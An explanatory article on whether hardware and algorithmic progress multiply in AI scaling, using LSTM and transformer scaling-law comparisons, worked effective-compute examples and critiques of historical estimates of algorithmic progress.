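# Do hardware and software progress multiply in AI scaling? What comparisons of LSTM and transformer scaling laws show

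## What does it mean to say that hardware and software progress multiply?

AI developers improve their models by training with more computation, which comes from better chips and bigger budgets, or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same computation. Forecasters usually treat hardware and software as separate factors and multiply them. Suppose chips and spending together give a developer 100 times more computation than a few years ago, and researchers made training algorithms 10 times more efficient over the same period. By this method, the developer now has the equivalent of 1,000 times the old computation.

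Multiplying hardware and software gains assumes that an algorithm that cuts the compute needed for a small training run tenfold will do the same for a large one. Experiments on LSTMs and the transformers that replaced them in language modeling have put this assumption in doubt.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an approximation for transformers. Running a transformer with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on one token, a word or piece of a word, takes about 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. The training compute C for D tokens is therefore C ≈ 6ND. By this rule, Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion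 parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

More compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in unseen text. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. The measure is old but still in use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers' models by it and released OpenAI's own record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used that record to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. We can't tell from a falling loss alone how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms.

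Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. A pure power law heads for zero, though, and they noted that real loss has to flatten out before it gets there. The usual remedy is to add a constant:

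L = E + a·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets its overall level, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

This one-variable law follows from a law in two variables, model size N and training tokens D. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) trained more than 400 transformers and fitted a formula with two reducible terms, one proportional to N^(−p) for the limits of model size and one proportional to D^(−q) for the limits of data. With a fixed compute budget C, a bigger model means fewer tokens, so some split between N and D gives the lowest loss. At that split, N grows as C^(q/(p+q)) and D as C^(p/(p+q)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate as compute grows, so together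 they form a single power law in compute with α = pq/(p+q). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) writes out this result.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes fitted values of p = 0.34, q = 0.28 and E = 1.69, which make α about 0.154. Because α is so small, reducing the loss through compute alone takes very large increases in compute. Ten times as much compute leaves 70% of the reducible loss in place, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much.

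The law holds only for well-balanced training runs. Chinchilla clearly outperformed an earlier model, Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times as many parameters and far less data. An algorithm's compute-optimal frontier is the lowest loss it can reach at each compute budget when model size and data are well balanced. A fair comparison of two algorithms has to use their frontiers, since otherwise a loss caused by poor model sizing can be blamed on the algorithm. Developers often train commercial models off the frontier on purpose, giving a small model extra data because it is cheaper to run afterwards, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

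On logarithmic axes the frontier is a straight line once E is out of the way:

log(L − E) = log a − α·log C

The slope is −α, and changing a shifts the line without changing its slope. Subtracting the right E, the irreducible loss, matters, but E can't be observed directly and has to be fitted. In principle E is a property of the text, but the fitted value can also reflect limits of the method. For example, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher irreducible loss for diffusion models, which generate text differently, than for ordinary next-token models.

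### How LSTMs and transformers process text

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. At each step it computes a new hidden state, a list of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the current token. Gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1, control how much old memory stays and how much new information enters. Everything the network retains about earlier text has to fit into a fixed-size state, and information from 500 tokens back goes through 500 updates before it can affect the current prediction. The computation is also serial. As the teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, each state depends on the one before it, so extra processors can't reduce the number of sequential steps.

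Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, which has no running summary, in *Attention Is All You Need*. It uses an operation called attention. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In a language model, a mask blocks later tokens so that each prediction can use only the tokens before it. A token 500 places back is one step away, just as the adjacent token is, and the network can process all positions at once during training. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length.

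So the transformer has two possible advantages, which are easy to confuse. Parallel processing saves time on modern chips but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a comparison that counts FLOP doesn't measure that saving. If the transformer still does better in such a comparison, it must get more predictive accuracy from each operation. The short path between distant tokens is a plausible reason, because Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn.

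### Effective compute and the multiplicative model

If an old algorithm needs 10^21 FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs 10^20, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of ten at that loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of ratio and puts the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at roughly 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain more generally as a function f(C), where the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with compute C. A statement such as "ten times more efficient" gives the value of f at one compute budget, and the value may differ at others.

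Effective compute turns the same comparison around. It is the compute that a fixed reference algorithm, usually an older one, would need to match a given model. OpenAI has likened the idea to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012. The multiplicative model is the claim that the adjustment depends only on the date:

effective compute = A(t)·C

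Here C is physical compute and A(t) is the efficiency of the algorithms available at time t. At any single budget, effective compute is by definition some factor times C. The model is an empirical claim only because A(t) does not depend on C.

Putting effective compute into the reference algorithm's scaling law shows what this implies:

L = E + a·(A(t)·C)^(−α) = E + [a·A(t)^(−α)]·C^(−α)

Better algorithms lower the coefficient but don't change the exponent. On logarithmic axes, the new frontier is parallel to the old one and shifted left by log A(t). Such an improvement is scale-invariant. With α = 0.154, a tenfold algorithmic gain removes 30% of the reducible loss, whether the run uses 10^18 FLOP or 10^24. In the opening example, the hundredfold growth in compute cuts the reducible loss to about 49%, and the tenfold algorithmic gain cuts what is left to 70%. Applied in either order, the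 two gains leave about 35% of the original reducible loss, exactly what the reference algorithm would reach with 1,000 times the compute.

This is convenient for forecasting because a forecaster can extrapolate the two trends separately and then multiply them. If compute quadruples every year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold. To model a slowdown in compute growth, the forecaster can leave the software trend unchanged or predict it with a separate model of research effort. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a variable A, an "algorithmic multiplier", to convert training compute into effective compute.

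### Where the idea came from

The idea that hardware and software progress multiply comes largely from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper measured how much compute later networks needed to classify images as well as AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. The target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, with an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, trained mostly open-source versions of the later networks until each reached the target. They then calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images the network had processed.

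The required compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, in its original form, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. GoogLeNet (2014) cut compute 4.3-fold, a series of smaller networks brought the total reduction to 25-fold by 2018, and EfficientNet reached 44-fold by needing 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. The exact figure is uncertain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have made the gain 30-fold, according to Hernandez and Brown. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule used in training often changed the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four.

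They then combined this with a trend in hardware and spending. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient at matching AlexNet, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called the two trends "somehow multiplicative" and flagged this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest. That caution was justified, because the factor of 25 measures only how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, which took about 3 × 10^17 FLOP to train by OpenAI's figures. Multiplying it by 300,000 applies it to training runs of a completely different size.

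Hernandez and Brown had some evidence that the choice of target mattered little. When they repeated the exercise with a higher target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, they found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. But that covers only two targets on one image task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later studied about a hundred vision models and concluded that estimates made this way can vary by around a factor of ten, with harder targets giving larger gains. It attributed this to early models, which may need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match recent ones. If so, the gap between old and new algorithms widens as the target rises, which is hard to reconcile with a constant A(t). Epoch's central estimate was that efficiency doubles every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months that includes Hernandez and Brown's figure.

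Their paper also includes an early comparison of recurrent networks and transformers. On English-to-French translation, a transformer matched a 2014 LSTM system with 61 times less compute, and a larger transformer matched a stronger 2016 LSTM system with 9 times less. Because the two LSTM systems used different algorithms, these results can't show whether the transformer's advantage over a single algorithm grows or shrinks with scale.

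A separate question is whether software improvements multiply with each other. If one trick doubles efficiency and another triples it, using both won't necessarily increase it sixfold. Hernandez and Brown warned that such gains may combine in a "hard to predict, non-linear manner". That could be true even if their combined gain were the same at every scale. The multiplicative model, as the term is used here, is only about whether software multiplies with compute.

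### The rival account

The rival idea is that some algorithms change the exponent. The new frontier is then steeper than the old one, so the two lines spread apart and the compute-equivalent gain rises as compute grows. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted algorithmic advances into compute-independent ones and compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear at larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found evidence that their exponents differ. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a scale-dependent technique whose compute-equivalent gain is 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. In this dispute, hardware and software progress "compound" when the gain from software grows with compute.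 The answer to the opening sum then depends on where researchers measured the tenfold gain. If they measured it at the old budget, the developer with 100 times more compute has more than 1,000 times the old effective compute. If they measured it at the new budget, 1,000 is right, but the same algorithm would have given less than a tenfold gain at the old budget.

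## What happens to effective compute if a better algorithm changes the scaling exponent?

If a better algorithm changes the scaling exponent, effective compute is no longer a fixed multiple of physical compute. It becomes a power of it, and the scaling law is enough to show why. Suppose an old and a new algorithm train on the same text, so that they share the irreducible loss E, and have these compute-optimal frontiers:

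L = E + a_old·C^(−α_old)

L = E + a_new·C^(−α_new)

Let C_old be the compute the old algorithm needs to reach some loss, and C_new the compute the new one needs. At equal loss, the reducible losses are equal too:

a_old·C_old^(−α_old) = a_new·C_new^(−α_new)

Rearranging gives

C_old^(α_old) = (a_old/a_new)·C_new^(α_new)

and raising both sides to the power 1/α_old leaves C_old by itself:

C_old = k·C_new^(α_new/α_old), with k = (a_old/a_new)^(1/α_old)

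With the old algorithm as the reference, C_old is the effective compute of a run that uses the new algorithm and C_new of physical compute. If the two exponents are equal, the power is 1 and we are back at the multiplicative model, with k as the constant efficiency factor. If they differ, the compute-equivalent gain is

C_old/C_new = k·C_new^(α_new/α_old − 1)

which is itself a power of compute. The ratio of the exponents sets this power, so going from 0.06 to 0.09 has the same effect on it as going from 0.2 to 0.3.

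Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* represents a software innovation as a shift of the whole capability-versus-compute curve to the left. If the new curve is also steeper, no single shift describes the improvement.

### A worked example

Take an invented pair of algorithms with exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, close to the values Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and transformers. Suppose they reach the same loss at 10^14 FLOP. The ratio of the exponents is 1.5, and the crossing point gives k:

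10^14 = k·(10^14)^1.5 = k·10^21, so k = 10^(−7)

A run of the new algorithm with 10^20 FLOP then matches an old-algorithm run with 10^(−7)·(10^20)^1.5 = 10^23 FLOP, a 1,000-fold gain. With 10^22 FLOP, the new algorithm matches the old one at 10^26 FLOP, a 10,000-fold gain. For this pair of algorithms, the gain is the square root of C_new/10^14, so running the same new algorithm with 100 times more compute makes the gain 10 times larger.

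The difference looks much smaller when measured in loss. The new algorithm's reducible loss is 34% below the old one's when each uses 10^20 FLOP, and 42% below when each uses 10^22 FLOP. These percentages correspond to large compute ratios because the old algorithm's exponent is so small that it needs 1,000 times more compute to cut its reducible loss by 34%. For the same reason, small changes in either exponent change the gain a lot. If the new exponent were 0.085 instead of 0.09, with the same crossing point, the gain at 10^22 FLOP would be about 2,150-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

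An improvement can be described by the compute it saves at a fixed level of performance or by the performance it adds at a fixed compute budget. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made the same distinction for a capability scale built from benchmark scores. They treated capability as a straight-line function of the logarithm of training compute. An innovation that lifts the line adds the same amount of capability at every budget, while one that steepens it adds more at larger budgets. They considered the fixed-budget view especially important for asking whether better software could rapidly improve AI with little or no growth in computing resources.

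### Adding growth rates or scaling them up

The two accounts also differ in how effective compute grows over time. In the multiplicative model, the logarithm of effective compute is log A(t) + log C(t), so the growth rates of software and hardware add. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute about every 8.4 months, and assumes that physical compute doubles about every 6 months. Together they give about 3.4 doublings a year, 1.4 from algorithms and 2 from compute. Over the whole period, a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and a million-fold increase in compute multiply to a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

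With the invented pair, once developers have adopted the new algorithm,

log(effective compute) = log k + 1.5·log C

and effective compute grows 1.5 times as fast as physical compute on a logarithmic scale. If physical compute quadruples every year, effective compute grows eightfold, because 4^1.5 = 8. A forecaster who assumes the multiplicative model would divide eight by four and conclude that algorithms are becoming twice as efficient every year. In fact, nobody has discovered anything since the new algorithm arrived.

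This mistake is easy to make because researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard method to the Solow residual. Economists use that residual, the part of economic growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't explain, to estimate technological progress. The AI version credits algorithms with the growth in capabilities that compute doesn't explain. If the exponent has changed, part of that growth does come from compute.

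As long as compute keeps quadrupling, the two accounts fit the same history equally well. They separate when its growth changes:

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Effective compute if software doubles efficiency every year | Effective compute if the new algorithm has a 1.5 times higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 32-fold | 64-fold |
| 4-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 2.8-fold |
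| none | 2-fold | no growth |

The last column assumes that researchers find no further improvements. Measuring any further improvements against the old algorithm exaggerates them. A change that halves the compute the new algorithm needs would count as a 2.8-fold gain, since 2^1.5 is about 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference algorithm. A series of ever larger runs with the new algorithm shows steady algorithmic progress relative to the old algorithm and none relative to the new one.

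Cunningham and colleagues also give a more extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing to capability until compute grows. The changing-exponent model is milder, because a developer limited to 10^20 FLOP still gets the full 1,000-fold gain from switching algorithms and could gain again from a third algorithm with an even higher exponent. The developer misses only the increase in that gain that larger compute budgets would have brought.

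### Whose budget is held fixed?

In the worked example, we calculated the gain for both runs with the new algorithm from the new algorithm's budget, but we can also calculate it from the old one's. If a developer has trained a model with the old algorithm and 10^20 FLOP, solving 10^20 = 10^(−7)·C_new^1.5 shows that the new algorithm would have needed C_new = 10^18 FLOP, a gain of 100. "The gain at 10^20 FLOP" can therefore mean 1,000 or 100, depending on which algorithm uses the 10^20 FLOP.

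| Budget held fixed (FLOP) | Gain if the new algorithm has this budget | Gain if the old algorithm has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^17 | 32 | 10 |
| 10^20 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10^23 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^26 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The two columns differ because they compare the algorithms at different losses. With 10^20 FLOP, the old algorithm reaches a higher loss than the new one, and the two frontiers are closer together at that higher loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by stating the gain at a given loss. It also expresses the gain as a function of the standard transformer's compute, which is the old algorithm's budget in the paper's comparisons.

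For two pure power laws, we can convert between the columns by raising the gain at the old algorithm's budget to the power α_new/α_old. The result is the gain when the new algorithm has that same budget. With a ratio of 1.5, a gain of 100 becomes 1,000, but a gain of 1.2 becomes only about 1.3. A gain in the hundreds or thousands therefore means little unless we know which algorithm's budget it refers to.

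The gain function f(C) of Gundlach and colleagues takes the old algorithm's compute as its input. For the invented pair of algorithms, it is the cube root of C/10^14, so f(10^20) = 100. They call a single value of the function a gain multiplier. If the function is constant, an experimenter can measure the same multiplier at any loss both algorithms reach. If it increases with compute, as it does here, the multipliers for successively larger models will rise even though the function itself stays the same. Someone who sees only the multipliers may mistake this rise for a series of new inventions.

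Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers can test a scale-invariant improvement at one scale but have to test a scale-dependent one at many. Two scales would be enough if both frontiers were known to be exact power laws, but real measurements are noisy and frontiers can bend.

The choice of budget also matters for the estimate that made the multiplicative model popular. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute as how far developers would have had to scale up 2012 models to match those of 2018. This definition holds the newer models' budget fixed, whereas their factor of 25 holds AlexNet's fixed. The two would agree if the gain were constant, but they differ widely for the invented pair. A developer who measured a 100-fold saving on an old run of 10^20 FLOP, then moved to the new algorithm with 100 times more compute, would calculate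 a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute when the true increase is a million-fold. Hernandez and Brown did think 25 was probably too low, partly because the first system to reach a new capability may need at least 100 times less compute than scaled-up versions of its predecessors.

### Why there is no unique way to divide the credit

Suppose the developer wants to know how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from software. Going from the old algorithm at 10^20 FLOP to the new one at 10^22 raises effective compute from 10^20 to 10^26, or six orders of magnitude. The extra compute alone would have added two orders of magnitude, and the new algorithm alone would have added three. The remaining order of magnitude appears only when the developer makes both changes, because the new algorithm multiplies effective compute by 1,000 at 10^20 FLOP and by 10,000 at 10^22. This interaction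 term equals (α_new/α_old − 1) times the growth in compute in orders of magnitude, here 0.5 × 2 = 1.

How much of the total gain we attribute to compute and how much to the algorithm depends on which we assume changes first. If compute grows first, it accounts for two orders of magnitude and the algorithm for four, but if the algorithm changes first, each accounts for three. The data give no reason to prefer either sequence.

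Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the Epoch AI study of vision models, faced a similar problem with compute, data and algorithms. They used Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all six possible orders of the three factors. *Algorithmic progress in language models* follows the same approach. In the invented example, the Shapley average gives 2.5 orders of magnitude to compute and 3.5 to the algorithm, splitting the interaction equally. This is a reasonable accounting convention, but it doesn't show how much progress would have occurred without one of the factors, which a policymaker might want to know. In the example, progress would have been three orders of magnitude without more compute and two without the new algorithm.

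Progress measured in loss or accuracy depends on the order of the changes even under the multiplicative model, so the need for Shapley values is not in itself evidence that exponents have changed. The example at the start of the previous section combined a hundredfold growth in compute with a tenfold algorithmic gain, with α = 0.154. If compute comes first, it removes 51% of the original reducible loss and the algorithm removes another 15%. If the algorithm comes first, it removes 30% and compute removes 36%. When progress is measured as the logarithm of effective compute, the multiplicative model attributes two orders of magnitude to compute and one to the algorithm, whichever comes first. If the algorithm changes the exponent, their contributions depend on the order of the changes even on this scale.

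### Other ways a constant multiplier can fail

The frontiers of the two hypothetical algorithms cross at 10^14 FLOP, and below that the new algorithm is worse. With 10^12 FLOP, it only matches the old algorithm at 10^11, so its gain is 0.1. Two power laws with the same irreducible loss and different exponents always cross, though possibly at a budget so small that neither law applies there. Frontiers with a constant gain between them are parallel and never cross, so if one algorithm really is better at small scale and the other at large scale, the gain can't be constant.

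Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to ordinary computer programs. A program whose running time grows in proportion to the size of its input, N, can be slower than one whose time grows with N² if it takes many steps per item. If the first takes 1,000·N steps and the second N², the second is faster until N reaches 1,000. They also mention an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when it had only as much compute as a convolutional network from 1989. *Algorithmic progress in language models* warns that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists such reversals among the things a single number for effective compute leaves out. In the experiments of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the compute-dependent techniques hurt small models but roughly matched the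 baseline as model size increased. This is consistent with approaching a crossing point, although it doesn't prove that the techniques would have outperformed the baseline in still larger models. Because of such reversals, a laboratory that tests a good algorithm with little compute could wrongly reject it.

A gain can also depend on scale when developers keep the same architecture and only correct how they divide compute between model size and data. Suppose the two reducible terms of the loss shrink as N^(−0.3) and D^(−0.3), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It is then best to increase N and D each as C^0.5, where C is the compute budget, which makes the reducible loss fall as C^(−0.15). A developer who wrongly increases N as C^0.7 can increase D only as C^0.3. The data term then falls as C^(−0.09) and dominates the reducible loss at large budgets.

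At one budget, the wrong rule gives the right split, so correcting it gains nothing. At 10,000 times that budget, the correct rule saves a factor of about 2.6 in compute, and at 100 million times, a factor of about 31. The gain also grows at smaller budgets, reaching about 2.6 at a ten-thousandth of that budget. Neither a constant nor a single power law fits this pattern. The correction also doesn't move the frontier, since the developer had been training away from it. Gundlach and colleagues count the division of a budget as part of the training algorithm, and derived a gain of this shape for the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's.

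The constant multiplier fails most completely when the old algorithm has a higher loss floor. The derivation assumed that both algorithms approach E, the floor set by the text itself, but a limited method may level off above it. Suppose the old algorithm in the example levels off above E by a tenth of the reducible loss at the crossing point. The new algorithm reaches that level at about 10^25 FLOP. As it approaches that point, the compute the old algorithm would need to match it grows without limit, and beyond that point no amount is enough. The gain could be called infinite there, but Gundlach and colleagues more carefully call the gain function undefined.

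Hernandez and Brown's training curves contain a small-scale version of this. VGG-11, an image network from 2014, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every accuracy that AlexNet reached, so it was less efficient by their usual measure. But with further training, it became more accurate than AlexNet ever did. Each curve is for a single network of fixed size, and a larger AlexNet might have become more accurate, so the curves don't establish an error floor for the whole algorithm. They show that a compute ratio measured at an old accuracy target can miss what a new method adds. When the ratio becomes astronomically large, Hernandez and Brown recommended looking at the whole graph of performance against compute.

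Over a limited range of budgets, a higher floor is hard to distinguish from a lower exponent. If a researcher subtracts the same E from both algorithms' losses, the curve for the algorithm with the higher floor gradually flattens. A short stretch of that curve looks almost straight, with a shallower slope than the other algorithm's. The two explanations then give similar gains within the measured range but very different gains far beyond it.

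## Can the historical record of language models tell the two accounts apart?

Researchers have published the losses of hundreds of language models, some trained with more than a hundred million times as much compute as others. These data have yielded a famous estimate of algorithmic progress. Despite the wide range of compute, they provide very little evidence about scaling exponents, which would show whether newer algorithms have steeper frontiers or merely shifted ones.

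### From 231 models to a yearly rate

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. This gave them 231 usable models, published between 2012 and 2023. For each model, they had the publication date, number of parameters N, number of training tokens D, and loss on a standard test text, either Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text.

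They started from the two-variable scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let the date multiply both inputs:

L = E + a/(N·e^(g_N·t))^p + b/(D·e^(g_D·t))^q

A language model published t years after the reference date is treated as having e^(g_N·t) times its actual parameters and e^(g_D·t) times its actual data. The exponents p and q are the same for every year and architecture, so this is the multiplicative model with two inputs.

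The preferred fit gave p = 0.068 and q = 0.040. Effective parameters grew by about 6% a year and effective data about 2.5-fold. Compute is proportional to N·D, so effective compute grew about 2.6-fold a year. Refitting the law to 100 resampled versions of the dataset gave a median halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The data determine the combined rate reasonably well, but not how it divides between parameters and data. Neither rate differed significantly from zero on its own, and resamples that raised one lowered the other.

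The 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the trend to 2023 from 2014, the year of the earliest model with known training compute. The interval around the halving time makes this figure very uncertain. Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months produces a gain of about 20,000-fold, but the ends of the interval produce 340-fold and more than 100 million-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Hardly anyone in 2014 would have trained a language model with enough compute to reveal a gain that large. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to reconstruct the total from experiments.

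The Shapley analysis in the same paper attributes 60–95% of the performance improvement to compute and data scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share shrinks over time, from about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to about 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The researchers think this is most likely because spending on compute sped up. But the analysis assumes the fitted scaling law, which has a single pair of exponents for all architectures. If transformers turn extra compute into lower loss more effectively than LSTMs do, the calculation can attribute part of the benefit of switching to transformers to compute scaling.

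The same problem affects the paper's estimate for the transformer itself. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues multiplied the reducible loss of every transformer by a single constant, which they fitted to the data. The fitted constant lowered the reducible loss by 4.6%, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP (interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP. The two gains are close because the formula could produce almost nothing else, so they are not evidence that the transformer's advantage barely depends on scale. A constant factor on the loss leaves both exponents unchanged, and the small rise from 6.6 to 7.2 comes only from the changing balance between the parameter term and the data term. The researchers acknowledge that their figure could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

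They warn more generally that some old techniques may stop working in larger models, and some new ones may do little in small models. In a side calculation, they find that switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing a compute budget to Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for PaLM, a much larger 2022 model. They therefore don't think their results show that a tiny model with all the modern innovations could match a huge one.

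### Letting the exponents change

The team tried the rival account. They compared 15 versions of the scaling law, with about 90 specifications in total, by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the law to the rest and predicting the omitted model's loss. Some versions gave each test text its own exponents. Three others, numbered 13 to 15, allowed for different kinds of scaling exponent, two of them with exponents that change over time. The researchers included these three partly because earlier work had found that recurrent networks and transformers scale differently.

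The versions with changing exponents predicted the missing losses almost as well as the preferred one, typically explaining 88–91% of the variation, compared with about 91% for the preferred version. This very slightly favors constant exponents, but I wouldn't expect the comparison to be sensitive, because most of the variation in loss comes from differences in compute that both accounts handle well. An exponent that depends only on the date is also an odd way to represent the hypothesis that LSTMs and transformers differ, because it treats an LSTM and a transformer from the same year alike.

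Two other checks in the paper address the question more directly. In one, the researchers let the yearly rate of progress change once, at a chosen date. They found much faster progress after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, while placing the change at other dates between 2016 and 2020 usually made only a marginal difference. Either a steeper frontier for transformers or an ordinary burst of invention could cause a break like this. The researchers didn't consider the result strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they didn't rule out a weaker one.

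In the other check, they tracked how much compute later models needed to match three levels of performance. The requirement halved every 14.9 months at the level they labelled Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months at GPT-2's and every 6.9 months at Gopher's. If exponents have changed, the requirement should fall faster for harder targets. Gopher's level was the hardest of the three, and the requirement there fell faster than at Megatron-LM's but more slowly than at GPT-2's. With so few models of known compute near each target, this ordering could easily be noise.

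### Compute and date rise together

The underlying difficulty is that developers had more compute and better algorithms every year. As in the earlier example where compute quadrupled every year, one past switch to a higher exponent can look just like steady invention. If we leave out the irreducible loss, as the preferred fit does, log L falls at the same rate in both histories when

α_new/α = 1 + g/h

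Let g and h be the yearly growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts them at 1.4 and 2 doublings a year, so the ratio (g + h)/h is 1.7. Along the main trend, a single past switch to an algorithm with a 1.7 times higher exponent would therefore look the same as steady invention that halves compute requirements every eight months.

Models that depart from the trend of newer methods being used at larger scale could distinguish the two accounts. A small model built with recent methods should show the full gain if the multiplier is constant, and a much smaller gain if the exponent has changed. A large model built with old methods would be even more useful, but almost nobody trained one. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the large ones are mostly recent.

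The measurements are also too rough for fine distinctions. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 10% in the preferred fit. Switching from whole words to pieces of words can cut perplexity by around 30% in an otherwise unchanged LSTM, as much as three years of progress, and many developers made that switch around the time the first GPT models appeared. Cleaning up the test text differently can account for another 10%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues argue that such inconsistencies are too small to overturn their overall rate. That seems right, but a difference in slope between two groups of models is much harder to detect than an overall rate.

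### Developers choose their compute

Comparing models from the same year avoids the link between compute and date but introduces a different bias. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that using a yearly efficiency factor assumes every developer has the same algorithms at the same date. But some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers decide how much to spend after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests.

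Whitfill simplifies the law to its data term and adds a quantity ε for how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of that year's average:

ln L = constant − q·ln D − r·t − q·ε

The rate of algorithmic progress is r/q, which converts the yearly fall in loss that isn't due to data into an equivalent growth in data. Nobody records ε, so the regression leaves it out. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to data, so the estimate of q is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they use less data, because they can get good results without it, the estimated rate is too high.

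Whitfill considers either a positive or a negative correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality plausible. A firm with a strong engineering team may have the best algorithms and the biggest dataset, while a firm that already leads the market has less reason to pay for more data. In simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates and a true growth rate of 45% a year, the estimated growth rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

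Whitfill judged the actual size of the bias by comparing exponents. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put q at about 0.37, but the historical fit put it at 0.04. Dividing the same r by a q nine times larger cuts the estimated rate of progress to a ninth. Over the whole period, this correction would divide the logarithm of the 22,000-fold gain by nine, reducing the gain to about threefold.

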